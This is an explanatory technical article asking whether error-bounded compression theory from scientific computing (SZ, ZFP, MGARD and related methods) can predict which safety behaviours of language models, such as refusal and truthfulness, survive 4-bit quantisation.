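# Whether error-bounded compression theory can predict which safety behaviours survive in quantised language models

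## Quantised language models and the safety behaviours at stake

Quantisation means storing or computing a language model's numbers with fewer bits, rounding each one to the nearest of a few allowed values. Developers do it because the models are large. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, takes up 14.96 GiB in its 16-bit form. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) cut it to about 4.6 GiB with a popular 4-bit format, and the smaller version produced text nearly twice as fast on the same processors.

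The same numbers also store what the model learned in safety training, when developers teach it to refuse harmful requests, answer truthfully, avoid bias or stop revealing knowledge they want removed. Rounding sometimes weakens these behaviours, and can do so without making the model's ordinary writing worse. Scientists who compress simulation output face a similar problem. They limit in advance how far any number may change, and they have theory for how much those changes can affect the results they care about. If that theory also applied to language models, a developer could predict from the rounding which safety behaviours would survive. The comparison is always with the full-precision model, the 16-bit or 32-bit version from which the quantised one is made.

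### From tokens to a next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token (a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it. The layer computes a query vector for the current token and a key and a value vector for every token so far. It compares the query with each key and adds up the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. The rest of the layer processes each token separately. It lengthens the token's vector, scales some entries up or down, and returns the vector to its original length.

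After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program then picks the next token, either the one with the highest score or a random draw weighted by probability, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates refusals the same way as any other text, one token at a time.

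The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, and training fixes them. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, counts seven such matrices in each layer of a standard model, each of which multiplies incoming vectors. The activations are these vectors, which the model computes anew for every prompt. The attention cache (also called the KV cache) stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. It grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations a server handles at once, and for long texts it can take more memory than the weights.

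### Rounding with a shared scale

With b bits a computer can distinguish 2ᵇ values, so 4 bits give sixteen. The usual scheme takes a group of weights, finds the largest magnitude in it, and spreads the allowed values evenly over that range. In the symmetric version that Jokar describes, the scale s, the stored code q and the restored weight ŵ are

s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1),  q = round(w / s),  ŵ = s · q.

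Here the scale is also the quantisation step, the distance between neighbouring allowed values. For a group of 32 weights whose largest magnitude is 0.70, the step at 4 bits is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. A weight of 0.234 is 2.34 steps from zero, so the file stores the code 2 and the model computes with 0.20. The error is 0.034, within the limit of half a step (0.05). At 8 bits the step shrinks to 0.70 / 127, about 0.0055, and the model uses 0.2315 for the same weight.

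If one of the other 31 weights is changed to 2.8 and the rest stay the same, the 4-bit step becomes 0.40. The weight of 0.234 is then rounded to 0.40, and every weight in the group smaller than 0.20 in magnitude becomes zero. Smaller groups limit this error to fewer weights but require storing more scales.

The half-step limit holds only for values inside the range that the codes cover. Some methods deliberately shrink this range to get a finer step for the ordinary values, and the error has no fixed limit for the few values left outside.

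Newer chips compute directly with a 4-bit floating-point format, FP4, whose allowed values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign. The gaps between these values grow from 0.5 near zero to 2 at the ends of the range, so the largest possible rounding error depends on where a number falls. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* likens the format to a ruler with fifteen marks, too few for a whole matrix to share one scale. The MXFP4 variant gives each block of 32 values its own scale, which must be a power of two. NVFP4 gives each block of 16 values a scale with finer gradations.

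### Methods applied after training

Plain rounding handles each weight independently. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and chooses rounded weights Ŵ that keep each layer's output close to the original. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes this as minimising ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the layer's original weights and X is its input. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply large activations, then rescales them before rounding to reduce their rounding error. Neither method explicitly optimises for safety, so if the sample text contains no harmful requests, neither directly preserves the weights that produce refusals.

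GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The name has also come to cover the rounding schemes used with the format. The older Q4_0 scheme stores one scale for every 32 weights. The "K-quants" arrange weights in blocks of 256 and give smaller groups inside each block their own scales. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits and the M stands for "medium", between the small and large variants. Kurt notes that llama.cpp keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, so not every part of a 4-bit file is stored at 4 bits.

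All of these methods round the weights once, before anyone uses the model. The weight errors are therefore the same for every prompt, although their effect depends on the activations they multiply. With a quantised attention cache, the program rounds keys and values as it produces them, so the errors change with the prompt, and it uses the rounded versions to compute later tokens. A developer can quantise the weights and the cache independently. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4KV4 means that the weights, activations and cache are all 4-bit.

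### Formats in use in late 2026

Model weights are commonly quantised to four bits. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026), a study of quantised models that write code, calls this the most widely adopted setting. *Offline AI Modules* (2026), a design for voice systems that run without a network, recommends the 4-bit format Q4_K_M as its default. New models still reach local users in this form. For example, the suggested command on Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-E4B-GGUF* page, from October, downloads a 4-bit K-quant.

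The large developers have moved towards training with the rounding already in place. Jokar examined the 4-bit models that companies had released. Several were mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many sub-networks and sends a token through only a few. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking keep their experts at 4 bits and leave attention at higher precision. NVIDIA (2026) made the NVFP4 version of its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning by distillation, training the rounded model to imitate the original. Thinking Machines Lab went further with Inkling 2 Small, whose expert layers computed their outputs in NVFP4 from the start of training (*End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, November). Such a model has no separate rounding step at the end, so there is no obvious full-precision version to compare its refusals with.

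| Format | Bits per value, with scales | Values sharing a scale | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | none | full-precision baseline |
| FP8 | about 8 | varies | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 16 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Inkling 2 Small |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 32 | expert weights of gpt-oss-120b |
| INT4 | 4, plus scales | 32 | expert weights of Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Q4_K_M | about 4.5 | sub-groups of a 256-weight block | local use through llama.cpp |

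Caches are shrinking too. DeepSeek (2026) says that V4.1-Flash, released in September, needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk space for its cache that the previous generation did, and presents this as a way to cut the cost of running agents. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists an FP4 main cache among several architectural changes that contribute to the saving. DeepSeek labels the published weights as FP8, so one model can store its weights and cache at different precisions.

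### The safety behaviours and their tests

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. To measure it, a tester sends a fixed list of such requests, such as the public collection AdvBench, and labels each answer as refusal or compliance. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past refusals, for instance by placing the request inside a story, and jailbreak success is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under such an attack. Either rate can change without the other, since a model may decline every plain request and still answer disguised ones.

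Safety measurements depend on people or models labelling answers, and these labellers sometimes disagree. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists sorted answers into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and error, which covered gibberish and repetition. The error label matters with quantised models because a broken answer neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with it. The linguists' agreement was moderate (0.623 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and a language model acting as judge matched the human labels 92% of the time. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), two judge models agreed on 89.9% of 11,470 answers. With labels this noisy, a gap of two or three percentage points between a model and its quantised version deserves some suspicion.

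Many studies measure bias with BBQ, a set of short scenes involving people from different social groups. Some scenes do not say who did what, so the unbiased answer is that one cannot tell, and researchers count how often the model picks the person who fits the stereotype. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a popular falsehood. Some researchers have a judge label the model's written answer, while others, including Kurt, give the model a list of answers and measure how much probability it puts on the true ones.

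Multiple-choice tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can completely miss that a model has lost its ability to refuse. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which others had deliberately removed this ability. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the same as the intact model. On open questions, however, only 63% of its answers were safe, compared with 93% for the intact model. Any prediction about a model's safety therefore needs to specify which test is used to measure it.

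Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. To test whether quantisation brings that knowledge back, a tester asks the original model, the unlearned model and a quantised copy of the unlearned model the same questions about the removed material. Recovery is the part of the score lost through unlearning that returns after quantisation. Unlike the other safety behaviours, unlearning fails when quantisation restores correct answers that the full-precision unlearned model no longer gives.

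### Perplexity, and why engineers rely on it

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The tester runs the model over a passage, takes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

Kurt measured a perplexity of 7.32 for full-precision Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This means the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, about the same as in an even choice among seven tokens. Perplexity rose to 7.33 with the 8-bit Q8_0, 7.56 with Q4_K_M and 8.96 with Q3_K_S, the most aggressive 3-bit format.

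The test is attractive because it needs no labelled answers or judge, llama.cpp includes a tool that runs it, and it averages over so many tokens that even slight damage shows up. Kurt describes the existing guidance on choosing a GGUF format as mostly anecdote and perplexity.

Perplexity is less good at showing what the damage will do. Three of Kurt's 5-bit formats share a perplexity of 7.43, yet score 79.1, 78.5 and 75.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Offline AI Modules* reports perplexity rising by up to 6.4% while task accuracy stayed stable, and treats perplexity as a diagnostic rather than a pass mark. Its release checks add a fixed set of 20 prompts covering greetings, recognising what the user wants, simple questions and short instructions, but not harmful requests. Kadadekar describes a wider habit among developers of screening quantised models for quality first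 and testing their safety later, if at all. Average perplexity over encyclopaedia articles reveals little about how a model handles harmful requests, because hardly any of the tokens in those articles come from such requests.

### What counts as a successful prediction

A successful prediction must specify which behaviour will fail first, at what precision and in which model, before anyone runs a safety test on the quantised model. For example, it might specify that in a given model, refusal of plain harmful requests fails at Q3_K_S and holds at Q4_K_M, while truthfulness holds at both. The prediction may use the rounded weights and the full-precision model, including that model's internal vectors and scores on harmful prompts, but not the quantised model's answers to the safety tests.

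The tester must set a threshold for failure before testing, because the order in which behaviours fail can depend on the thresholds chosen. For refusal, a reasonable threshold is Kadadekar's, a drop of at least ten percentage points from the baseline.

"Precision" has to mean the format and the method, because the number of bits alone does not determine how much a model's behaviour changes. Q4_K_M and GPTQ are both nominally 4-bit, but the largest change in refusal across the six models in Kadadekar's study was 2.73 points with Q4_K_M and 51.36 with GPTQ. More bits do not reliably improve performance. In Kurt's study, a 5-bit format had the best average over five ordinary benchmarks, slightly ahead of the 6-bit, 8-bit and full-precision versions, though the margin over full precision may be noise.

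A guarantee can also be true but useless. If the theory only predicts a refusal rate between 0 and 100%, no test could contradict it and a developer learns nothing from it. Perplexity already ranks quantisation formats by overall damage and takes very little compute to measure, so error-bounded theory must predict failures that this ranking misses to be useful in practice.

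## How scientific compressors keep error within a chosen bound

Large simulations often produce more data than scientists can store. Climate institutes pool their results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Projects, whose third round produced 40 terabytes of data. The fifth produced 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) and the sixth about 28 petabytes, according to *Lossy Compression of Scientific Data*, a workshop report by Cappello, Baker and colleagues (2025). *What to Support when You're Compressing*, by Cappello, Underwood and colleagues, describes a cosmology simulation that the Frontier supercomputer could run but whose output would take up almost 10 petabytes. Each array of numbers fills 32 terabytes, each snapshot needs at least 14 arrays, and the science needs at least 20 snapshots.

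According to *SZ3* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), lossless compression, which restores every bit, usually shrinks scientific data by a factor of about 2, but applications usually need more than 10. The last digits of floating-point numbers look almost random, so they contain little repetition for lossless compression to exploit. Scientists therefore have to discard some of those digits, and without a limit on the resulting error, they risk reporting a discovery that the compression created.

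Climate scientists are especially wary of lossy compression, partly because the institute that compresses the data often doesn't know how others will analyse it. Someone may later look for extreme values or a slight shift in the seasons. A limit on the error in every value holds whatever the later analysis is. Similarly, the developer of a quantised model doesn't know in advance which prompts users will send.

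### Absolute, relative and pointwise relative bounds

Let x be an original value and x̃ the value that comes back after decompression. An error bound limits the difference between them, and the common versions differ in what they measure it against:

- **Absolute:** |x − x̃| ≤ e for every value.
- **Value-range relative:** |x − x̃| ≤ r · (largest value − smallest value).
- **Pointwise relative:** |x − x̃| ≤ r · |x|, so each value has its own limit.

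Suppose an array runs from 0 to 1,000 and contains the values 2 and 800. An absolute bound of 0.01 allows an error of 0.01 in each value. A value-range relative bound of 0.001 allows an error of 1 in each, which is half the smaller value. A pointwise relative bound of 0.001 allows an error of 0.002 for the value 2 and 0.8 for the value 800.

A value-range bound is an absolute bound that the program calculates from the range of the data. It saves the user from choosing a separate number for every variable and unit, but one extreme value can make it nearly meaningless. In *Significantly Improving Lossy Compression for Scientific Data Sets Based on Multidimensional Prediction*, Tao, Di and colleagues (2017) worked with a climate variable whose values run from about 10⁻³ to 10¹¹. A value-range bound of 10⁻⁴ on that variable would allow errors of up to about ten million.

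Compressors usually enforce a pointwise relative bound by taking logarithms of the data, compressing them under an absolute bound and reversing the logarithm after decompression. *A Survey on Error-bounded Lossy Compression for Scientific Datasets* (Di, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a pointwise relative bound r on the data corresponds to an absolute bound of log(1 + r) on log|x|. Zeros need separate treatment because they have no logarithm and the bound allows them no error.

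Dropping digits from a floating-point number also gives errors that grow with the value. When Di and colleagues remove the last digit from 12.34 and 123.4, the errors are 0.04 and 0.4. The FP4 format behaves roughly like this, while ordinary 4-bit integers give every weight in a group the same absolute error limit.

These bounds limit the largest error, not the average error. If one value in a million is wrong by 10 and the rest are exact, the root mean squared error is only 0.01. Perplexity is also based on an average, so it can change very little when damage is rare.

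### SZ: predict, then round the miss

SZ is a family of compressors that go through the data in a fixed order and predict each value from its neighbours. On a two-dimensional grid, a common predictor adds the value to the left and the value above, then subtracts the one diagonally between them. The program does not store the value itself. It takes the miss, which is the true value x minus the prediction p, divides it by twice the bound e, and rounds to an integer q:

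q = round((x − p) / 2e),  x̃ = p + 2e · q.

With an error bound of 0.1, a compressor might predict 3.00 for a value that is actually 3.47. It divides the difference, 0.47, by twice the bound, 0.2, to get 2.35, which it rounds to 2 and stores. On decompression, the program makes the same prediction, adds 2 × 0.2 and gets 3.40, so the error is 0.07, within the bound.

The factor of two guarantees the bound because it divides the possible misses into intervals 0.2 wide, and no point in such an interval is more than 0.1 from the middle. This is the half-step rule from model quantisation, with a step of 2e, except that the user of SZ chooses the step directly.

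The compressor must predict from reconstructed neighbours, because the decompressor won't have the original values. Suppose the next true value is 3.95 and the predictor repeats the previous value. Predicting from the reconstructed 3.40 gives a miss of 0.55, a code of 3 and a reconstruction of 4.00, which is off by 0.05. If the compressor had predicted from the original 3.47, the miss would have been 0.48 and the code 2. The decompressor would then have added 0.40 to its own 3.40 and produced 3.80, an error of 0.15. This is over the bound after only two values, and later errors could add to it.

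Prediction is harder when the compressor must use reconstructed values instead of the originals. Tao and colleagues measured how often predictions fell within the error bound on climate data. A predictor using two layers of neighbouring points succeeded for 37.5% of points with original values, but for only 6.5% with reconstructed ones. The success rate of the simpler one-layer predictor fell only from 21.5% to 19.2%, and one layer became the default.

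SZ then compresses the codes with Huffman coding, which gives the most common codes the fewest bits. This saves space when predictions are good, because most codes are then zero or close to it. If a prediction error is too large for the available codes, SZ marks the point as unpredictable and stores its value separately, still within the bound.

Liang and colleagues point out that only the rounding step introduces error. Tao, Di and colleagues (2018) show in *Optimizing Lossy Compression Rate-Distortion from Automatic Online Selection between SZ and ZFP* that, as a result, the error in each reconstructed value equals the error from rounding the difference between its actual and predicted values. A bad prediction therefore makes the file larger but doesn't make the data less accurate.

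Compressed size can vary widely between datasets with the same error bound. In 2017 tests by Tao and colleagues with a value-range bound of 10⁻⁴, their version of SZ shrank X-ray data by an average factor of 5.2, climate data by 6.3 and hurricane data by 21.3. The original numbers had 32 bits each, so these factors correspond to about 6, 5 and 1.5 bits per value. The largest error they measured on the climate and hurricane data matched the requested bound to the two digits they reported.

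### ZFP: transform a block, then cut off the bits

ZFP divides the data into small blocks, 4 × 4 × 4 for three-dimensional data, and compresses each block independently rather than predicting values one at a time. Within each block, it first uses the largest exponent to convert the floating-point values to integers on a common scale. It then applies a transform similar to JPEG's along each dimension. If the data are smooth, a few of the resulting coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero.

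The program writes these coefficients one bit plane at a time, first the most significant bit of every coefficient, then the next bit of each, and so on. It can stop at any point, and the stopping rule determines what the user controls. zfp's *Compression Modes* describes the main options. In fixed-rate mode, the program stops when the block has used a set number of bits. At 8 bits per value, a three-dimensional block of 64 values gets 512 bits, whatever it contains. In fixed-accuracy mode, the program continues down to a bit plane set by the user's absolute error tolerance, so rough blocks take more bits than smooth ones. Fixed-precision mode keeps a set number of bit planes, which controls error relative to the largest value in the block.

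All of these modes discard bits from the coefficients, but the user cares about error in the data. The inverse transform mixes the coefficients to recover the data, which can make their errors add up. An orthogonal transform, for example, preserves the sum of squares. If it is applied to a block of four values and each coefficient is then off by 0.1, the inverse can put an error of 0.2 on one value and none on the other three. The sum of squared errors is 0.04 before and after, but the largest single error has doubled. Tao and colleagues (2018) prove this equality for orthogonal transforms in general, but it covers only the overall error, so a compressor that limits the error on each value has to allow for the worst case.

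ZFP keeps error within the user's tolerance by applying a stricter limit internally. According to zfp's *FAQ*, it first rounds the tolerance down to a power of two, so 0.1 becomes 0.0625, and then tightens the limit again for each dimension's transform. In three dimensions, the largest error is typically four to eight times smaller than the tolerance. A limit that covers the worst combination of errors can be far above the errors that usually occur, and this problem gets much larger in a neural network.

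Sharing an exponent across a block can strip small values of most of their digits or turn them into zero. In the FAQ's example, which uses four digits of precision, a block containing 14.1421, 0.271828, 0.00000314159 and 1 becomes 14.14, 0.27, 0 and 1.00 because the largest value sets the scale. Some simulations mark missing data with huge numbers such as 10³⁰, which can destroy the valid values next to them. The weight of 2.8 similarly wiped out its smaller neighbours in a 4-bit group.

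Even fixed-accuracy mode can exceed its error tolerance when that tolerance is tiny compared with the largest value in a block. On the climate variable that reached 10¹¹, Tao and colleagues requested an absolute error of 10⁻⁷ and found that ZFP had changed a value of about 6.94 by 0.12. According to ZFP's documentation, its arithmetic cannot meet such tolerances, so a stated error bound should be checked against the precision of the number format.

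### MGARD: details on successively coarser grids

MGARD removes some points from the full grid to leave a coarser one. It estimates the value at each removed point by interpolating between the remaining points, and keeps the difference between the actual value and the estimate as a coefficient. It then slightly corrects the remaining values to make up for the lost detail. It repeats this process on each coarser grid until it reaches the coarsest one, then rounds all the coefficients to evenly spaced values and encodes them compactly, much as SZ does.

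For three points with values 2.0, 2.7 and 3.0, if we leave out the correction, interpolating between the outer two gives 2.5 for the middle one, so the coefficient is 0.2. If rounding later raises both outer values by 0.05 and the coefficient by 0.05, the interpolated value also rises by 0.05 and the middle point is off by 0.10. An error on a coarse grid spreads to every finer point that depends on it. MGARD therefore rounds the coefficients in steps small enough that the errors from all levels together stay within the user's limit.

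The user can limit either the largest error in any value or the overall error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors). MGARD's developers have also proved bounds on the error in some results computed from the data.

### Fixing the error or fixing the size

| Method | What the user fixes | What varies with the data | Where rounding or cutting happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | largest error | file size | the miss from each prediction |
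| ZFP, fixed accuracy | largest error | bits per block | transform coefficients |
| ZFP, fixed rate | bits per block | error | transform coefficients |
| MGARD | largest or overall error | file size | coefficients at each grid level |
| 4-bit integer quantisation | bits per weight | error | the weights themselves |

Most model quantisation works like ZFP's fixed-rate mode. The developer chooses four bits per weight, and the largest weight in each group then determines the error limit. In the earlier example, a single weight of 2.8 raised that limit from 0.05 to 0.20 for all 32 weights. An error-bounded compressor would have kept the limit at 0.05 and the step at 0.10. The weight of 0.234 would still have become 0.20, and the weight of 2.8 would have needed the code 28. Codes from −28 to 28 take six bits, so the compressor would have had to use two more bits for every weight in the group or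 store the outlier separately.

The two approaches use the same arithmetic, and a program can often convert one into the other. SZ has no built-in way to request a given file size, but a tool from its developers estimates the size for each bound, so a user can search for a bound that gives the size they need. A model developer could search in the other direction, adding bits to each group until the group's error falls below a chosen limit.

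According to zfp's documentation, fixing the compressed size in advance usually gives far worse accuracy per bit, and is recommended only for users who must limit the size or need to read and write blocks in any order. Language models have similar needs, since the weights must fit in a known amount of memory and the chip has to find and unpack them quickly for every token.

### What a model developer can borrow

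A 4-bit model has error bounds, although nobody chose them. With simple rounding, the error in each weight is at most half its group's scale, which anyone can read from the file. The error can be larger with methods that cut off extreme values or that deliberately round some weights away from the nearest allowed value, as GPTQ may. For those methods, the developer can compare the original weights with the rounded ones and measure the largest error in each group. Both approaches give a separate bound for each group before the model answers any prompts.

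Error in activations and the attention cache is harder to bound because their range depends on the prompt. The limit can be known in advance only as a fraction of the largest value. With symmetric integers, the limit is half a step, which is 1/14 of the largest value (about 7%) at 4 bits and 1/254 at 8 bits. Turning this into an absolute bound requires an assumption about the largest value any prompt could produce.

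These errors are also large by the standards of scientific compression. Tao and colleagues treat error bounds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ of the value range as reasonable. In a group of weights that runs from −max to +max, the 4-bit error limit is 1/28 of the range, about 36 times the loosest of those bounds. Theory that works only for very small errors may therefore fail at four bits.

The high compression factors don't carry over to language model weights either. They depend on neighbouring values being similar, and according to zfp's FAQ, adjacent rows and columns of dense matrices rarely are. This matters less for predicting safety, because SZ keeps each value's error within the bound however poorly it predicts that value.

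The larger problem is that bounding the error in stored values doesn't guarantee that results computed from them are preserved. In the survey of nine scientific applications by Cappello, Underwood and colleagues, eight of the nine groups found it difficult to preserve the results they cared about with existing production compressors. Suppose SZ is run with a bound of 0.1. It could return 3.47 as 3.40 and 3.38 as 3.45. Both errors are 0.07 and the average is unchanged, but the order of the two numbers has reversed. A language model that always picks the highest-scoring token makes this kind of comparison at every step.

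## Quantities of interest and how tolerances are chosen

A quantity of interest is a result that scientists compute from data and care about more than the data itself, such as an average temperature or the energy of a particle. Compressors like SZ limit the error in each stored value, but the effect on the result depends on the calculation. Averaging tends to reduce errors, while even a tiny error can reverse the outcome of a comparison.

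### Linear results

A linear result multiplies each value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products: Q = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. If no value is off by more than e, then

|Q(x) − Q(x̃)| ≤ e · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

The sum in brackets is the amplification factor, the most that the calculation can multiply an error in its input. For the mean of 10,000 values, every coefficient is 1/10,000, so the factor is 1. With an error bound of 0.1 on each value, the mean can be off by as much as 0.1, but only if every value is off by the full 0.1 in the same direction. For the sum of the same values, the factor is 10,000, so the sum can be off by as much as 1,000.

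Errors usually partly cancel when values are averaged. Suppose they are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Each then has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or about 0.058, and averaging 10,000 of them divides this by 100, to about 0.0006. That is roughly 170 times smaller than the worst case of 0.1. A scientist who plans for the worst case may therefore keep far more precision than necessary, but relying on cancellation is risky if the errors are related. If all 10,000 values were 3.47 and the compressor returned 3.40 for each, the mean would be off by 0.07.

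In *Multilevel techniques for compression and reduction of scientific data*, Ainsworth, Tugluk and colleagues (2019) developed the theory that lets MGARD users set a tolerance on a result computed from the data. They point out that some users would accept large losses in the data as long as it still respected a law such as conservation of mass. For a linear result, MGARD computes an amplification factor called the operator norm, which relates the error in the result to a measure of the error across the whole dataset. If the norm is 5 and the user accepts an error of 0.001 in the result, MGARD compresses the data with an error bound of 0.0002.

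In *Maintaining trust in reduction*, Gong, Liang and colleagues tested this on XGC, a program that simulates the plasma in fusion reactors. Physicists who use it need errors of at most 10⁻³, relative to the range of values, in the data and in five results computed from it. The researchers first limited only the average error in the data, to 10⁻⁴. The data stayed within that limit for all 1,000 time steps. But as turbulence built up, the error in the density rose above 10⁻⁴ and the error in one of the temperatures rose above 10⁻³, so a limit chosen by checking the early steps would have failed later.

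They then set a tolerance of 10⁻³ on the density, a linear quantity, and MGARD kept the error within it at every step. The error in temperature still exceeded its tolerance, because the formula for temperature divides by the density and so is not linear. The guarantee covered only the density, for which MGARD had calculated the norm.

Knowing what the results depend on can also save space. The five plasma results depend mostly on broad patterns in the data, so Gong and colleagues had MGARD round fine detail more coarsely. This raised the compression factor from 44 to 76 at an error level of 10⁻³ in all five results.

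### Nonlinear results

The kinetic energy of a particle of mass 1 is ½v². If the velocity v is off by up to e, the energy can be off by up to |v|·e + e²/2. At v = 10 and e = 0.1, the energy could come out as 51.005 instead of 50, an error of 1.005. At lower speeds, the same e allows a smaller energy error.

| Velocity v | Energy ½v² | Largest energy error if v is off by up to 0.1 | Largest error in v that keeps the energy within 0.1 |
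|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.005 | 0.010 |

A single bound for all three particles would have to be 0.010, which is much stricter than the slower ones need. *Toward Quantity-of-Interest Preserving Lossy Compression for Scientific Data* (Jiao, Di and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each value its own bound. For example, x² stays within a tolerance τ of its original value if the error in x is at most √(x² + τ) − |x|. The paper also derives bounds for polynomials, logarithms and weighted sums, and rules for combining them.

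In tests on four simulation datasets, the method compressed up to four times as much as the best existing compressor at the same error in x². However, the file must also store the bounds, which cut the compression factor to about 2,100 on one field from a hurricane simulation with a loose tolerance. A program that tuned SZ by trial and error reached 2,900.

This approach needs a separate formula for each kind of result. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *QPET*, replace the formulas with an approximation that uses only the first and second derivatives of the result. If these are a and b at a given value, and t is the tolerance, the bound is

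(√(a² + 2|b|t) − |a|) / |b|.

For ½v² at v = 10, a is 10 and b is 1. With a tolerance of 0.1 the formula gives 0.010, as in the table.

When a result combines many values, QPET calculates two limits on the error in each value and uses the looser one. For a linear result with tolerance T, the first is the worst-case limit, T / (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). The second assumes that the errors are independent and symmetric around zero:

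c · T / √(2 · (a₁² + … + aₙ²) · ln(2/(1 − β))).

Here β is the required confidence, and c describes how tightly the errors cluster around zero (√3 if they are spread evenly). In an example with c = 2 and 99.99% confidence, each of 64 values in an average could be off by 3.6 times the tolerance on the average, whereas the worst-case limit would allow each value to be off by no more than the tolerance itself. In a sum of three values, the errors cancel too little to help, and the worst-case limit allows larger errors than the statistical one.

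Liu and colleagues acknowledge that compression errors are not always independent. QPET therefore recomputes the result from the decompressed data and stores exact copies of any values that push the result over its tolerance. If the assumption of independence is wrong, the file grows but the result stays within tolerance. On six datasets, adding QPET to general-purpose compressors improved their compression factors by up to 1,000% for the same tolerance on the result. QPET can check the result because it has the original data and a definition of the result to compute.

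### Yes-or-no results

Suppose a result depends only on whether x is positive, and the error bound is 0.1. If x is 0.4, the reconstructed value lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the result cannot change. If x is 0.03, the reconstructed value could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.13, so the result may change. A bound of 0.01 would guarantee the sign of 0.03 but not of 0.005. No bound, however small, can guarantee the sign of a value closer to zero than the bound.

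The amplification factor is infinite for a yes-or-no result, because an arbitrarily small error can change "no" to "yes" near the threshold. Small errors have no effect away from the threshold, so predicting whether the answer will survive requires comparing the error with the distance to the threshold. Refusal by a language model is also a yes-or-no result.

Isosurfaces are a common scientific example. An isosurface is the set of all points where a quantity has a chosen value z, such as a particular air pressure. To draw one, a program divides the grid into small cells and checks whether the value at each corner is above or below z. The surface crosses every edge whose two ends have values on opposite sides of z.

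Jiao and colleagues preserve the surface by limiting the error in each value x to |x − z|, its distance from the threshold z. Values far from z can take large errors, but those close to it must be nearly exact. They tested this on one field of the hurricane simulation, which has about 25 million cells, and tuned the other compressors to a similar compression factor of just under 60. SZ got the surface wrong in about 446,000 cells, ZFP in about 731,000, and MGARD, in its better setting, in about 413,000. The new method got none wrong, though the surface could still shift slightly within a cell.

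Critical points are places where a vector field, such as wind velocity, is zero, for example at the centre of a vortex. A rounding error can create or remove one. The compressor cpSZ calculates how far the vectors at the corners of each cell can change without affecting the critical points, and uses those limits as error bounds.

Other methods correct the data after decompression. *FFCz* (2026), which is about preserving the frequencies present in the data, describes several. One of them, MSz, edits the decompressed values to restore the regions into which a field's peaks and valleys divide it, while staying within the original error bound. All these methods require users to specify in advance which feature to preserve, so bounds chosen for a surface at one pressure don't protect the surface at another.

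### Predicting the error in results chosen later

Scientists often decide what to compute long after the data has been compressed and the original deleted. *TOPIQ* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the error in such results from a short statistical record saved during compression, usually less than 0.1% the size of the data. The user builds the result from simple operations, each with a rule for how it changes the average error and its variance. Multiplying by k, for example, multiplies the average error by k and the variance by k². The method gives a likely range for the error but doesn't guarantee that the error falls within it.

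Compression errors at neighbouring points are often correlated, because SZ predicts each value from its neighbours and ZFP transforms whole blocks together. This correlation affects the error in an average. TOPIQ measures the effect with an index α, the variance of the summed errors in a block divided by what it would be if the errors were uncorrelated. The standard deviation of 0.0006 for the mean of 10,000 values assumes that α is 1. If α is 100, the standard deviation is ten times larger, about 0.006.

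The measured values of α ranged from 1.7 to 4,111, depending on the compressor and the data. Randomly shuffling the errors brought α close to 1 in every case, so the higher values came from how the errors were arranged in space. For one cloud variable compressed with ZFP, the actual errors were 14.7 times as spread out as predicted by assuming α = 1.

Errors can also depend on the values being compressed. For simulated dark matter density compressed with a program called SPERR, ignoring this dependence biased the predicted average of x² by 8.72 standard deviations. Both problems faded in this case when the error bound was below about 10⁻⁴ of the value range, though other compressors behaved differently.

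With both effects included, the actual spread of errors was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the predicted spread in 514 of 552 tests. The tests covered, among other things, a small neural network with 1.28 million parameters. Most of the failures came from SPERR on weather data, where some regions were smooth and others changed abruptly. The variation within blocks differed by a factor of 939, too much for one value of α to describe.

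TOPIQ is less reliable than QPET when the quantity of interest is known in advance, but more flexible when it isn't. Liu and colleagues set up QPET to limit the error in averages of x² over fixed squares of 200 × 200 points, then computed the same average over random squares of 100 × 100. Up to 11% of the random squares had errors above the largest found on the original squares, and the worst error was four times as large. TOPIQ's predicted ranges covered 99.9% of the random squares.

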